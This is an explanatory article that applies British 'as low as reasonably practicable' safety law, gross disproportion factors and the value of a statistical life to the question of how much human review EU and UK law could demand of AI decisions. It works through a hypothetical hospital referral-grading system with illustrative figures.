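# How much human review of AI decisions would safety law require? ALARP, gross disproportion and the value of a statistical life

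## Why might human review of AI decisions need a minimum level of spending?

In human review of an AI decision, a person checks the decision and can change it, before or after it takes effect. Employers use AI systems to sort job applications, banks use them to score loans, and hospitals use them to rank patients by urgency. Lawmakers in the European Union and elsewhere now require human oversight of many such systems. Reviewers cost money, and AI law mostly doesn't specify how much review an organisation must pay for. Safety regulators have spent decades answering the same kind of question about machine guards and railway signals.

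A hospital might receive 10,000 referral letters a year from family doctors and use an AI system to grade each patient as urgent or routine. Occasionally the system grades a patient with early cancer as routine, and that patient waits for months. The hospital could have a nurse confirm every grade before the booking office acts on it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this approval a "gate", because nothing happens without it. They call a person who can step in, but need not, a "switch". The nurse might instead read the letters a few days after grading and move some patients up the list, which works only while there is still time to help them. Or the nurse might read a sample, such as one letter in twenty. In Baum and Laux's scheme, a periodic audit mainly changes how the system behaves later and does little for a patient whose letter has already been processed.

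Some organisations review by exception. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes a system for clinical trials that processes most reports of non-serious side effects by itself and passes only the cases it cannot handle to a person.

The case for human review is strongest for consequential decisions, those where an error can seriously damage someone's health, liberty, income or prospects. The EU's list of high-risk AI uses roughly covers these decisions. According to the National Law Review, it includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, along with AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

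The review rate is the share of an AI system's decisions that a person checks. The detection rate is the share of the AI's errors in the checked decisions that the reviewer catches and corrects. Suppose the hospital's system wrongly grades 90 of the 10,000 letters as routine. A nurse who reads a random half of the letters will see about 45 of those errors. At a detection rate of 60%, the nurse will correct about 27 of them, leaving the other 63 patients to wait.

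Detection rates are below 100% for well-known reasons. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence that people rely too much on automated outputs and miss errors, and that people with too little trust in a system override correct outputs. These wrongful overrides reduce the benefit of review.

Weak detection also makes each corrected error more expensive. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) models this for the American food-benefit programme, with an AI system that flags suspect payments for staff to check. A fifth of the flags are false alarms, and a check that fails to correct a real error still uses staff time. At the higher of two assumed success rates for staff, 21 jurisdictions could reach the error target by checking only flagged cases, compared with 17 at the lower rate.

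### Why an operator may buy too little

Expected harm is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm that the error does. If the AI system has a 1% chance of grading a letter wrongly, and a wrong grade does harm worth £2,000 on average, the expected harm is £20 a letter. Cost-benefit analysis compares what a measure costs with the money value of the harm it prevents. With a detection rate of 60%, a nurse's check prevents

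0.01 × 0.6 × £2,000 = £12

of expected harm. If the check costs £5, it is worth making. (All the hospital's figures are invented, and they leave out wrongful overrides. They also leave out delay, which Kandikatla and Radeljić count as a real cost of review in medical emergencies.)

The hospital pays the whole £5, but most of the £12 benefit goes to patients. Suppose the hospital bears a quarter of the harm, through compensation, complaints and repeat appointments. A check then costs it £5 and saves it £3, so a manager who looks only at the hospital's budget will not have the letter checked. Economists call the harm that falls on other people an external cost.

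A checking experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, also illustrates the gap. A full check took 27 minutes and a missed error wasted ten hours, so checking everything saved time on average once the chance of an error rose above 27/600, or 4.5%. A checker who bore only a quarter of those ten hours would have no reason to check until the chance reached 18%. The reviewer was an AI model, so its behaviour is not direct evidence about people. When told the true error rate, it checked either nothing or everything in almost every review and switched near the break-even point, even though partial checks would have had some value.

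Liability law largely determines how much of the harm an operator has to pay for. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to deal with the problems of evidence that AI creates in civil courts. It withdrew the proposal in February 2025, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that no successor is under consideration. Injured people can still sue under ordinary national law, but a patient who waited too long may never find out that an AI system graded the letter.

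An operator that would lose its customers after one publicised error may bear most of the harm from that error, or even a loss greater than the total harm. It may therefore pay for plenty of review without legal pressure. Even then, managers can undermine that review through the targets they set. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly among the obstacles to oversight.

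### The social optimum and the review floor

The social optimum is the level of spending at which the next pound spent on review prevents only a pound's worth of harm. More review makes society better off up to that point, after which the money would do more good elsewhere. The optimum usually falls short of checking every decision because some decisions are much riskier than others. The table divides the hospital's letters by the AI system's confidence in its grade, using the same £5 cost per check, 60% detection rate and £2,000 of harm per error.

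| AI system's confidence | Letters a year | Chance of error | Harm prevented by one check | Hospital's share of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 4% | £48 | £12 |
| Medium | 4,000 | 1% | £12 | £3 |
| High | 5,000 | 0.2% | £2.40 | £0.60 |

If the hospital considers only its own budget, it checks just the low-confidence letters, a review rate of 10%. Adding the medium-confidence letters would cost £20,000 and prevent £48,000 of harm, so the social optimum includes them and the review rate rises to 50%. Checking the high-confidence letters as well would cost £25,000 and prevent £12,000 of harm.

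Errors that spread can also put the optimum somewhere in the middle. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an AI agent whose unreviewed actions build on one another. Let *a* be the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, *h* the basic harm expected from an unreviewed action, and β the strength with which errors spread. The cost per action is then (1 − *a*)*c* + *ah*(1 + β*a*). If errors do not spread (β = 0), the answer is all or nothing: review every action when *h* exceeds *c*, and none when it does not. If they do spread and *h* is smaller than *c*, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is

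*a*\* = (*c* − *h*) / (2β*h*),

as long as that comes to no more than 1. For a low-stakes agent whose harm per action is a third of the review cost, the book's example gives *a*\* = 0.78, so that people review about a fifth of the actions. The model is conceptual, with no estimates behind its parameters, and it treats a reviewed action as harmless. A detection rate of 60% would weaken the case for each review accordingly.

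A review floor is the least human review that a rule would allow an operator to provide. To set it exactly at the social optimum, a regulator would need to know every operator's error rates, detection rates and costs. One floor for all hospitals will be too high for some and too low for others. A regulator worried about waste might therefore set it low, to catch only the worst operators. Lawmakers might instead set it above the optimum, reasoning that patients did not choose the risk and see little of the money the hospital saves.

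A minimum number of checks or a minimum spend also doesn't guarantee protection. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and spending on review does that only if it helps reviewers detect errors. Baum and Laux give the example of a person who must click "approve" on every decision and does so without thinking. The review rate is 100%, but the review provides almost no protection. The operator might have prevented more harm by spending the same money on a better AI system.

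### What European law requires now

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems but sets no general review rate or budget. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the article in full. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

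*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* says the Article requires that a human be able to override the system, but not that one be present. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to competent and trained staff with enough authority, but does not say how many. A hospital could therefore argue that it complies whether it has one trained nurse or ten for 10,000 letters.

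Article 14 does contain one number, which shows that legislators can write a quantity into the Act. Where an AI system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The review rate for matches acted on is therefore 100%, with at least two reviewers each. EU or national law may lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where legislators consider it disproportionate.

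Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, instead restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which on a natural reading requires a person to take part in every decision it covers. Baum and Laux argue that a perfunctory sign-off can meet that requirement, and that a well-prepared overseer under Article 14 of the AI Act may protect people better.

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test compliance with Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that reviewers have been trained and warned about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. This is cheap, but an operator could pass even if its reviewers catch very few errors. The auditor could instead watch reviewers work for a set period and record whether they spot and correct errors, which comes close to measuring the detection rate. Such studies need specialist staff, and their results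 may not apply to other workplaces. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", and an operator can later defend whatever it did as the best possible option. Vague standards also hurt careful operators, especially small firms that cannot afford a compliance department and may hesitate to use AI at all.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them but did not change the wording of Article 14. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. For some of those products, the Commission may limit the duties where product law already provides equivalent protection. Systems on the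 market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. A draft European standard on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), came out on 7 August 2026 for public comment until 7 October. DIN, the German standards body, says it contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to specify what share of a hospital's referral letters a nurse should read.

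Safety regulators have tools for deciding how much precaution to require. British law requires duty-holders, the people or organisations responsible for controlling a risk, to reduce it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means they must pay for a further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. To express that benefit in money, regulators in many countries use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total value of small reductions in risk across many people that together would be expected to prevent one death.

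## What does "as low as reasonably practicable" require?

British courts took their meaning of "reasonably practicable" from a case about a death in a coal mine. Joseph Edwards, who fitted timber supports at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a large part of its wall fell and killed him. The wall was hard clay with a hidden fault and no timber or lining to hold it up. His widow sued the National Coal Board, which ran the mine.

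Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, the Board had to keep the roof and sides of every such roadway secure. An owner who failed to do so could escape liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to prevent the failure, according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary of the case by the legal charity CASCAIDr. The Board argued that the wall had seemed strong, and that if the law required supports here, it would require them along every roadway in every mine, which would cost far too much.

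The Court of Appeal rejected that argument in 1949. The Board could have supported only some of the roadways. It had to work out which ones were dangerous enough to justify the expense, and it had not done so.

Lord Justice Asquith said that, before any accident happens, the owner must weigh the risk against the "sacrifice" needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner may refuse a safety measure only if the two are in "gross disproportion", with the risk tiny compared to the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows.

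In its guidance for inspectors, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main regulator of workplace safety, expects a duty-holder to consider a measure where the risk is unusually high or the measure unusually cheap, even if it would cost too much across the whole system. The hospital could argue, as the Board did, that it cannot afford to have a nurse check all 10,000 referral letters, but HSE would still expect it to consider a nurse check for some of them, such as those that the AI system grades with low confidence.

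### The 1974 Act and the burden of proof

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 made reasonable practicability the general standard for British employers. It requires them to protect their employees (section 2) and other people affected by their work (section 3) "so far as is reasonably practicable", as the safety magazine SHP (2023) points out. HSE treats this phrase and ALARP as the same test, although prosecutors must use the words of the statute.

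Breaking these duties is a crime, but it does not give an injured person a right to sue. Section 3 covers a hospital's patients but not someone whose bank wrongly refuses them a loan, because the Act covers only health, safety and welfare. Lawmakers who wanted an ALARP-style minimum level of human review for lending or hiring decisions would have to create it separately.

Section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In February 1975 an MP asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, defended the section, arguing that defendants would already have considered which precautions were practicable because the law obliged them to (Hansard, *Health and safety breaches proof*, 1975).

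In *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002), the Court of Appeal upheld the rule as justified, necessary and proportionate. It reasoned that employers choose to enter a regulated activity, are in charge of it, and must accept the controls that come with it. The prosecution must still first prove that the defendant owed the duty and that the work fell short of the safety standard, which under section 3 means that the work exposed someone to a risk.

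Prosecutors can usually do that without showing exactly what the employer did wrong. In *R v Chargot (trading as Contract Services) and others* (2008), the House of Lords held that prosecutors need only prove a risk of injury arising from the state of affairs at work. The employer must then prove its defence. If a prosecutor showed that the AI grading system put patients at risk of late treatment, the hospital would have to justify its review rate. A hospital that had never measured its nurses' detection rate would find that difficult. Because section 40 requires proof, it makes it harder to mount the after-the-fact defence that Langer and colleagues fear under Article 14 of the AI Act.

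### The order of the test

A duty-holder first identifies the hazard and the people it might harm. HSE limits this to reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, which would include an AI system's grading errors. The duty-holder then assesses the risk to a "hypothetical person", such as a healthy worker who spends exactly forty hours a week with the hazard. If the hazard affects groups differently, the duty-holder may need several hypothetical people. The hospital might use one patient with typical symptoms and another whose illness is rare enough for the AI system to misread.

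The next step is to apply relevant good practice, meaning controls that HSE already recognises as satisfying the law. These may appear in an approved code of practice, official guidance or a technical standard. A practice does not qualify merely because a whole industry follows it. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that a stricter practice adopted by a few ambitious employers does not automatically qualify either. HSE settles most cases at this stage, without any calculation, by comparing what the duty-holder does with what good practice requires.

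There is little established good practice for human review of AI decisions, though DIN's draft European standard might eventually supply some. For new technology, HSE expects duty-holders to follow whatever good practice exists and then consider whether they can do more.

To find out whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable, the duty-holder lists further measures that could reduce it. The hospital could have nurses check more letters, give them more time for each one, or pay for a more accurate AI system. HSE presumes that the duty-holder will adopt a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. If several measures meet this test, the duty-holder must choose the one, or the combination, that leaves the least risk, even if a less protective option is much cheaper.

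A weakness of this step is that someone has to think of the measures. The 61508 Association's *ALARP Framework* (2019), written for the process industries, raises the questions of who should propose them and what happens if nobody can think of one. According to its foreword, companies often treat ALARP as a box to tick at the end of a project, confirming that no simple improvements remain. A hospital that considered human review only after installing an AI system might find that the software books appointments before a nurse can step in.

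The duty-holder then compares the cost of each measure with the reduction in risk. Common sense is often enough. In HSE's example, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. In harder cases, a cost-benefit analysis can help.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through the case of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year and the plant will run for 25 years. For the deaths, the benefit of removing the risk is

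20 × £1,336,800 × 1/100,000 × 25 = £6,684,

where £1,336,800 is the value of preventing one death in 2003 prices. The injuries bring the total to £9,283. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject any measure that cost more than that. HSE multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor, which it thinks unlikely to exceed 10 in this case, and concludes that it might be reasonably practicable to spend up to about £93,000.

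These results depend on estimates that may be wrong by a factor of three or more, so HSE usually wants to see how the results change when the estimates do. For the hospital's high-confidence letters, a £5 check costs about 2.1 times the £2.40 of harm it prevents. But if the true error rate were 0.6% rather than 0.2%, each check would prevent £7.20 of harm and be worth making even without a disproportion factor. The hospital would need good evidence for the 0.2% estimate before using this calculation to justify skipping the checks.

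HSE also states in its principles for cost-benefit analysis that such an analysis "cannot form the sole argument of an ALARP decision". A duty-holder also cannot use one to argue against a statutory duty, excuse evidently poor engineering or justify an intolerable risk. To defend its review rate, the hospital would therefore also have to show that it had followed any relevant good practice and looked seriously for other measures.

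Finally, the duty-holder should record its reasons. At the most hazardous industrial sites, the ALARP demonstration should form part of the operator's safety report, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. Any duty-holder has reason to keep a record, because section 40 may require it to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. For the hospital, a useful record would include the AI system's error rates, the nurses' detection rate and the measures that managers rejected.

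### Whose risk and whose cost count

The duty-holder must count the risk of death, injury and illness to everyone its work affects, including employees, other workers and the public. This corrects the problem of external costs, because when the hospital decides whether to pay for a £5 check, it must count the £9 of harm to patients as well as the £3 that would fall on its own budget.

The cost side of the comparison includes only the duty-holder's own costs. The hospital could count nurses' wages, training and any lasting loss of productivity, but not costs that fall on patients. It could not base its estimate on a needlessly expensive version of the measure. It would also have to subtract any savings, for example from fewer repeat appointments.

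Review can also create risks. If a safety measure shifts some of the same hazard onto other people, HSE subtracts the added risk from the benefit. Its example is a ventilation system that protects workers by pumping fumes out towards the public. By the same reasoning, the hospital should subtract the harm done when a nurse wrongly moves an urgent patient to the routine list.

A duty-holder's inability to pay is no defence. HSE ignores the size and finances of the organisation so that all duty-holders face the same standard. A struggling hospital and a wealthy private clinic using the same AI system for the same letters would have to provide the same review. If the hospital could not afford that review, it would have to control the risk in some other way or stop using the system for those letters.

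HSE accepts that it cannot reject a design if the essence of the business depends on it, and the question is then how to reduce that design's risks. An operator might argue that this applies to a service that promises instant decisions, which could not exist with a person checking them. HSE expects such cases to be rare, since most businesses can achieve their aim in several ways. For example, a hospital needs its letters graded safely and on time, and it could do that with or without full automation.

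### The three bands of risk

ALARP does not by itself set an upper limit on risk. If every further precaution were extremely expensive, a duty-holder could pass the test while exposing people to great danger. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) adds a limit. It sorts risks into three bands, using a framework first developed for nuclear power stations.

| Band | Annual risk of death for a worker | Annual risk of death for a member of the public | What HSE expects |
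|---|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop the activity, save in exceptional cases |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until further cost would be grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

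The public limit applies to risks imposed on people "in the wider interest of society". HSE calls all these figures guidelines and says that most British industries keep risks well below the upper limits. In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 construction worker in 21,000 died at work. The limits apply to the risk to a single person, and HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that could kill many people at once.

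A "tolerable" risk is one that society is willing to live with in return for some benefit, provided that someone controls it properly. Not everyone has to be content with it. The legal duty still applies to risks below 1 in a million, so a hospital could not skip a cheap and effective check just because the risk was already tiny.

HSE's figures are for a year, whereas an AI system's error rate is usually for one decision. To convert one into the other, let *p* be the chance that a single decision causes a person's death and *n* the number of such decisions about that person in a year. When *p* is small, the annual risk is roughly *n* × *p*. Suppose that one wrong grade in 2,000 leads to a death that a correct grade would have prevented. The hospital's error rates then give these results without review:

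| AI system's confidence | Chance of error | Risk of death from one decision | Decisions a year that reach the public limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% | 20 in a million | 5 |
| Medium | 1% | 5 in a million | 20 |
| High | 0.2% | 1 in a million | 100 |

A patient with one letter a year faces a risk well below the public limit of 1 in 10,000, whatever the AI system's confidence. For most patients, the comparison of cost and benefit would therefore determine how much review the hospital had to provide. But a patient with a chronic illness might be the subject of 20 medium-confidence decisions a year, about scans, test results and medicines as well as referrals, and would reach the limit. If nurses checked every decision and caught 60% of the errors, that patient's annual risk would fall from 100 in a million to 40 in a million, inside the tolerable band.

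The hospital could not avoid this result by assessing each AI system separately. HSE tells duty-holders to consider the "full picture" and not to look at hazards in isolation or in slices of time. The 61508 Association likewise assumes that a process plant must show each worker's overall risk of death. However, a duty-holder answers only for risks that it can control. If a patient's family doctor, pharmacy and hospital all used AI, each could keep its own share of the risk below 1 in a million while the patient's total risk exceeded that level. None would have to calculate the total.

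HSE has proposed numerical limits for very few kinds of risk, mainly the risk of death. Many important AI decisions have no measurable link to anyone's death, so the bands would not set a limit on, for example, how often an AI system may wrongly reject job applicants.

### Stricter wording in European law

EU law on medical devices, which can include AI systems, gives manufacturers less scope to reject safeguards because of cost. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires them to reduce risks "as far as possible", which it defines as far as they can go "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". On this wording, a manufacturer could refuse a safeguard that delayed treatment so much that patients lost more than they gained, but could not refuse one simply because it was expensive.

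The regulation also ranks the types of safeguard. Manufacturers must first make the design safe, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then turn to warnings and training. The manufacturer of an AI grading system could not start by instructing nurses to double-check its results.

Certifiers disagreed over the same phrase in the older EU directives. LRQA, a certification company, told manufacturers they could not use ALARP to bring in economic considerations. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group (2017), writing for the organisations that certify devices in Europe, warned that a strict reading gave manufacturers no point at which to stop reducing risk and might deprive patients of affordable devices. The current regulation's definition sets a stopping point based on medical benefit rather than money.

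The European Commission once tried to overturn the British wording for workplaces. A 1989 EU directive required employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", and its preamble said that safety should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations. The Commission objected that a British employer could escape responsibility by proving that a precaution would have been grossly disproportionate. The United Kingdom replied that this defence was narrow, that the employer had to prove it, and that it took no account of the employer's finances.

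The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in June 2007 (*Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom*, 2007). It held that the directive did not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault. On the extent of the duty, the Court found the breach unproven because the Commission had accepted that employers need not remove all risk but had not explained clearly enough what they did have to do. The Court did not rule that employers may always weigh safety against cost.

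European trade unions feared that governments would read the judgment broadly. ETUI-REHS's *ETUC fears for recent ECJ judgement on workers' health and safety* (2007) described the judgment as accepting that financial considerations can limit an employer's duty, and quoted a union official who thought it might encourage states to cut back workers' rights. The Court's reasoning was narrower than this description, but the ruling left "so far as is reasonably practicable" in British law.

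## How far must the cost exceed the benefit before a measure may be refused?

The gross disproportion test becomes a formula once the cost and the benefit are both in money. Let *C* be the cost of a safety measure, *B* the money value of the harm it would prevent, and *k* the disproportion factor. The duty-holder must adopt the measure unless

*C* > *k* × *B*.

If *k* is 1, this is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If *k* is 3, the duty-holder must spend up to £3 to prevent £1 of harm.

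A small change in *k* can decide whether the hospital reads half its letters or all of them. Checking a high-confidence letter costs £5 and prevents £2.40 of harm. If *k* is 2, the hospital would have to spend at most £4.80 on a check, so it could leave all 5,000 of these letters unread. If *k* is 3, the limit rises to £7.20 and it would have to check every one.

### The factors in use

No statute fixes *k*. HSE says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on how to decide when a cost is grossly disproportionate. HSE has no algorithm of its own and expects a judgement in each case, on the principle that the ratio of cost to benefit may be higher where the risk is higher.

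The figures safety specialists quote mostly go back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. John Locke, a former director general of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about 2 where the risk is low and about 10 where it is high. HSE, which dates its submission to 1987, says its nuclear inspectors started from these numbers and its inspectors of other major hazards use similar rules of thumb. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now oversees safety at Britain's nuclear sites, still repeats them to its inspectors in its October 2025 guidance, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*.

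Nuclear companies also use a sliding scale. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, from a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton, describes a factor that falls from 10 at ONR's "basic safety level", the top of the tolerable band, to 1 at its "basic safety objective", the bottom (Fingleton, 2025). The table multiplies the value of preventing one death in HSE's chemical plant example, £1,336,800 in 2003 prices, by each factor.

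| Rule of thumb | Situation | *k* | Most that a duty-holder must pay to avert one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B | Workers | Up to 3 | £4.0 million |
| Sizewell B | Public, low risk | 2 | £2.7 million |
| Sizewell B | Public, high risk | 10 | £13.4 million |
| Sliding scale | Top of the tolerable band | 10 | £13.4 million |
| Sliding scale | Bottom of the tolerable band | 1 | £1.3 million |

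Fingleton gives the factor only at the two ends of the sliding scale, so the values in between depend on how they are interpolated. For a yearly risk to the public of 1 in 100,000, which lies between the band's limits of 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, a straight line between the ends gives a factor of about 1.8. If each tenfold rise in risk instead multiplies the factor by the same amount, the factor is about 3.2. A duty-holder could therefore refuse a measure costing 2.5 times its benefit under the first method but not the second.

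Few duty-holders do this calculation. Nuclear companies routinely estimate how much a measure would reduce risk, but Fingleton found that they seldom compare the reduction with the measure's cost, and that most of their ALARP assessments rest on qualitative argument. ONR asks for this kind of argument too. Its inspectors want to know what more the company could do and why it should not do it.

### Train protection on Britain's railways

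The cost of one railway safety measure exceeded its benefit by enough to justify refusing it. In December 1988, 35 people died in a collision near Clapham Junction in London. Faulty signal wiring caused it, but Anthony Hidden, who led the public inquiry, also recommended Automatic Train Protection (ATP), which continuously monitors a train's speed and applies the brakes if the driver goes too fast or is about to pass a red signal.

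British Rail estimated in 1994 that fitting ATP across the network would cost about £14 million for each death averted. The government then valued the prevention of a death on the roads at roughly £0.75 million. The cost was therefore about

£14 million / £0.75 million ≈ 19

times the benefit. Even a factor of 10 would have required the railway to spend only £7.5 million per death averted. In 1995 ministers accepted that it need not fit ATP nationwide.

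The result depended heavily on the value of preventing a death. If that value had been £2 million, the ratio of cost to benefit would have been 7, and a disproportion factor of 10 would have required ATP.

The railway instead adopted the cheaper Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), required by regulations made in 1999. At selected signals, such as those protecting junctions, TPWS brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. It does not supervise the driver between signals and may not stop the fastest trains in time.

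Once a railway has TPWS, it has to judge ATP by the deaths that TPWS does not prevent. If TPWS prevents 70% of the deaths that ATP could prevent, adding ATP would avert only the remaining 30%, and its cost per death averted would rise from £14 million to about £47 million. For the same reason, a hospital that already had one nurse checking each letter would find a second nurse harder to justify. The hospital would still have to choose the safest measure that passed the test.

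In October 1999, before the railway had fitted TPWS, a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and 31 people died. ATP would have stopped the train. British Rail's estimate had already assumed that some accidents of this kind would happen, so the accident did not by itself show that the calculation was wrong, though it made the 1995 decision look much worse. Two years earlier, seven people had died at Southall when a train passed a red signal with its ATP switched off.

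### Why multiply the benefit at all?

A factor above 1 is commonly justified by uncertainty in the estimates. A duty-holder who has underestimated the risk will refuse measures that were worth taking, and people may die. But uncertainty alone does not justify a large factor. Suppose the hospital's best estimate of the error rate for high-confidence letters is 0.2%, with a one in four chance that the true rate is 0.6%. The average is 0.3%, so a check prevents £3.60 of expected harm rather than £2.40. Allowing for this uncertainty is the same as applying a factor of 1.5, which is still too low to justify a £5 check.

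Analysts may also have allowed for uncertainty before they apply the disproportion factor. If an engineer doubles each of three inputs as a precaution, the estimated benefit is eight times too high, and a disproportion factor of 3 makes it 24 times too high. ONR's consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), asks duty-holders to consider how such margins combine.

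A better version of the argument is that the figures may be biased, because the duty-holder usually prepares them and saves money if the cost looks high. ONR warns its inspectors about inflated costs. For instance, a power company that extends a planned shutdown to install a safety device is allowed to count only the cost of the extra days, not of the whole shutdown. A factor of 2 would cancel the effect of a company doubling its cost estimate, but it would also make an honest company spend too much. Where a regulator has the resources to check the figures, doing so is more accurate than applying a factor.

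People also defend the factor by arguing that duty-holders impose risks on others. A factor of 1 already accounts for this, because *B* includes all the harm to patients. A higher factor gives a pound of harm to patients more weight than a pound of cost to the hospital. A legislator might well want that where the patients had no say and the operator kept the profit. The argument is weaker for a public hospital, where spending on checks leaves less money for other patients.

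The Sizewell B factors do not follow this reasoning consistently either. The factor is up to 3 for workers, who are paid and know something about the hazards, but 2 for members of the public facing a low risk, who may know nothing about it.

A sliding scale better reflects a concern for fairness to the people at greatest risk. It would apply a factor of 10 to a chronically ill patient whose risk from many AI decisions adds up to the public limit, and a factor of 1 to a patient who receives one high-confidence letter a year. Society may reasonably refuse to let a few people bear so much of the risk, even if protecting them costs more per death averted.

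The remaining reason for a high factor is aversion to disaster. British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear* attributes the industry's pursuit of zero risk to how severe people think a nuclear failure would be. Large accidents do cause harm beyond the deaths, such as evacuations and lasting contamination, but ONR tells inspectors that the benefit of a measure usually includes avoiding clean-up costs and wider social and economic harm. A factor meant to cover the same losses counts them twice. It could still account for public dread, which is harder to price. Aversion to disaster does not help to justify a high factor for the hospital's ordinary errors, which harm one patient at a time.

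Economists object to any large factor because the extra money could save more lives elsewhere. With the 2003 value and a factor of 10, the law could require a duty-holder to spend £13.4 million to avert one death. If other safety measures could avert deaths for £1.34 million each, the same money would avert ten. On this view, a factor above 1 is efficient only where the estimated benefit is lower than the true benefit.

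The objection depends on the money going to the better use. In a public hospital with a fixed budget it often would, because £25,000 not spent on reading high-confidence letters can pay for scans. A private clinic that saves the same sum may pay it to shareholders, which helps no other patient. The economists' case is therefore strongest for public bodies and for industries whose customers pay for safety through their bills. Their case is also about where to set *k*, so it doesn't justify a duty-holder skipping the medium-confidence letters, which are worth checking even with a factor of 1.

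### Is the word "gross" part of the law?

The words "gross disproportion" come from *Edwards* and do not appear in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. A judge in a higher court rejected them in 2011.

In *Baker v Quantum*, knitting industry workers whose hearing had suffered from factory noise claimed compensation under the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. The Supreme Court found for the employers by a majority. Lord Mance, in the majority, called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". In his view, an employer only had to show that it had done all that was reasonably practicable.

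Older cases are also inconsistent. Fingleton quotes an early ruling in which the test was only whether the time, trouble and expense of a precaution were "disproportionate" to the risk. Judges later added "gross". He reports that lawyers disagree about whether Lord Mance's remark binds the lower courts.

A lower English court must follow the reasoning on which a Supreme Court decision depends, but may depart from a remark that the decision did not need. Lawyers disagree about whether the decision depended on this remark. Those who think it did can point out that the meaning of "reasonably practicable" was in dispute in the case. Their opponents can answer that the majority also judged whether a workplace was "safe" by the standards of its time, so the employers could have won whatever "reasonably practicable" meant. The case was also a civil claim under an older Act, whereas breach of the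 1974 Act is a crime.

Regulators have not changed their approach. ONR still tells inspectors to apply the gross disproportion test, citing *Edwards* and later rulings as authority.

Either reading would give the same result in many cases. ATP, with a cost 19 times its benefit, could be refused under both. A check on a medium-confidence letter would be required under both, since it costs less than the harm it prevents. The dispute matters for measures that cost somewhat more than they are worth. A check on a high-confidence letter, with a cost 2.1 times its benefit, is arguably disproportionate but hardly grossly so, and the hospital cannot be sure which test a court would apply.

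### The plan to change the test

Fingleton's taskforce reported in November 2025 that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and blamed regulation for much of the cost. Recommendation 8 asked the government to replace gross disproportion, through secondary legislation under the 1974 Act, with a test of what is "proportionate". A decision-maker would consider:

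- the nature of the hazard
- how likely it is to occur
- how much harm it could do, and to how many people
- the cost, time and difficulty of the measure
- any relevant policy guidance from a minister or regulator
- whether the measure might prevent or limit a desirable activity

The law firm Burges Salmon, which made a submission to the taskforce on this subject, says the recommendation seeks to give effect to Lord Mance's remark. However, the recommendation goes further than the remark. Its list has no weights and no factor *k*, so two inspectors could apply it to the same hospital and reach different review rates. An operator could also use the last item to argue that checking every letter would eliminate the speed the hospital bought the AI system for.

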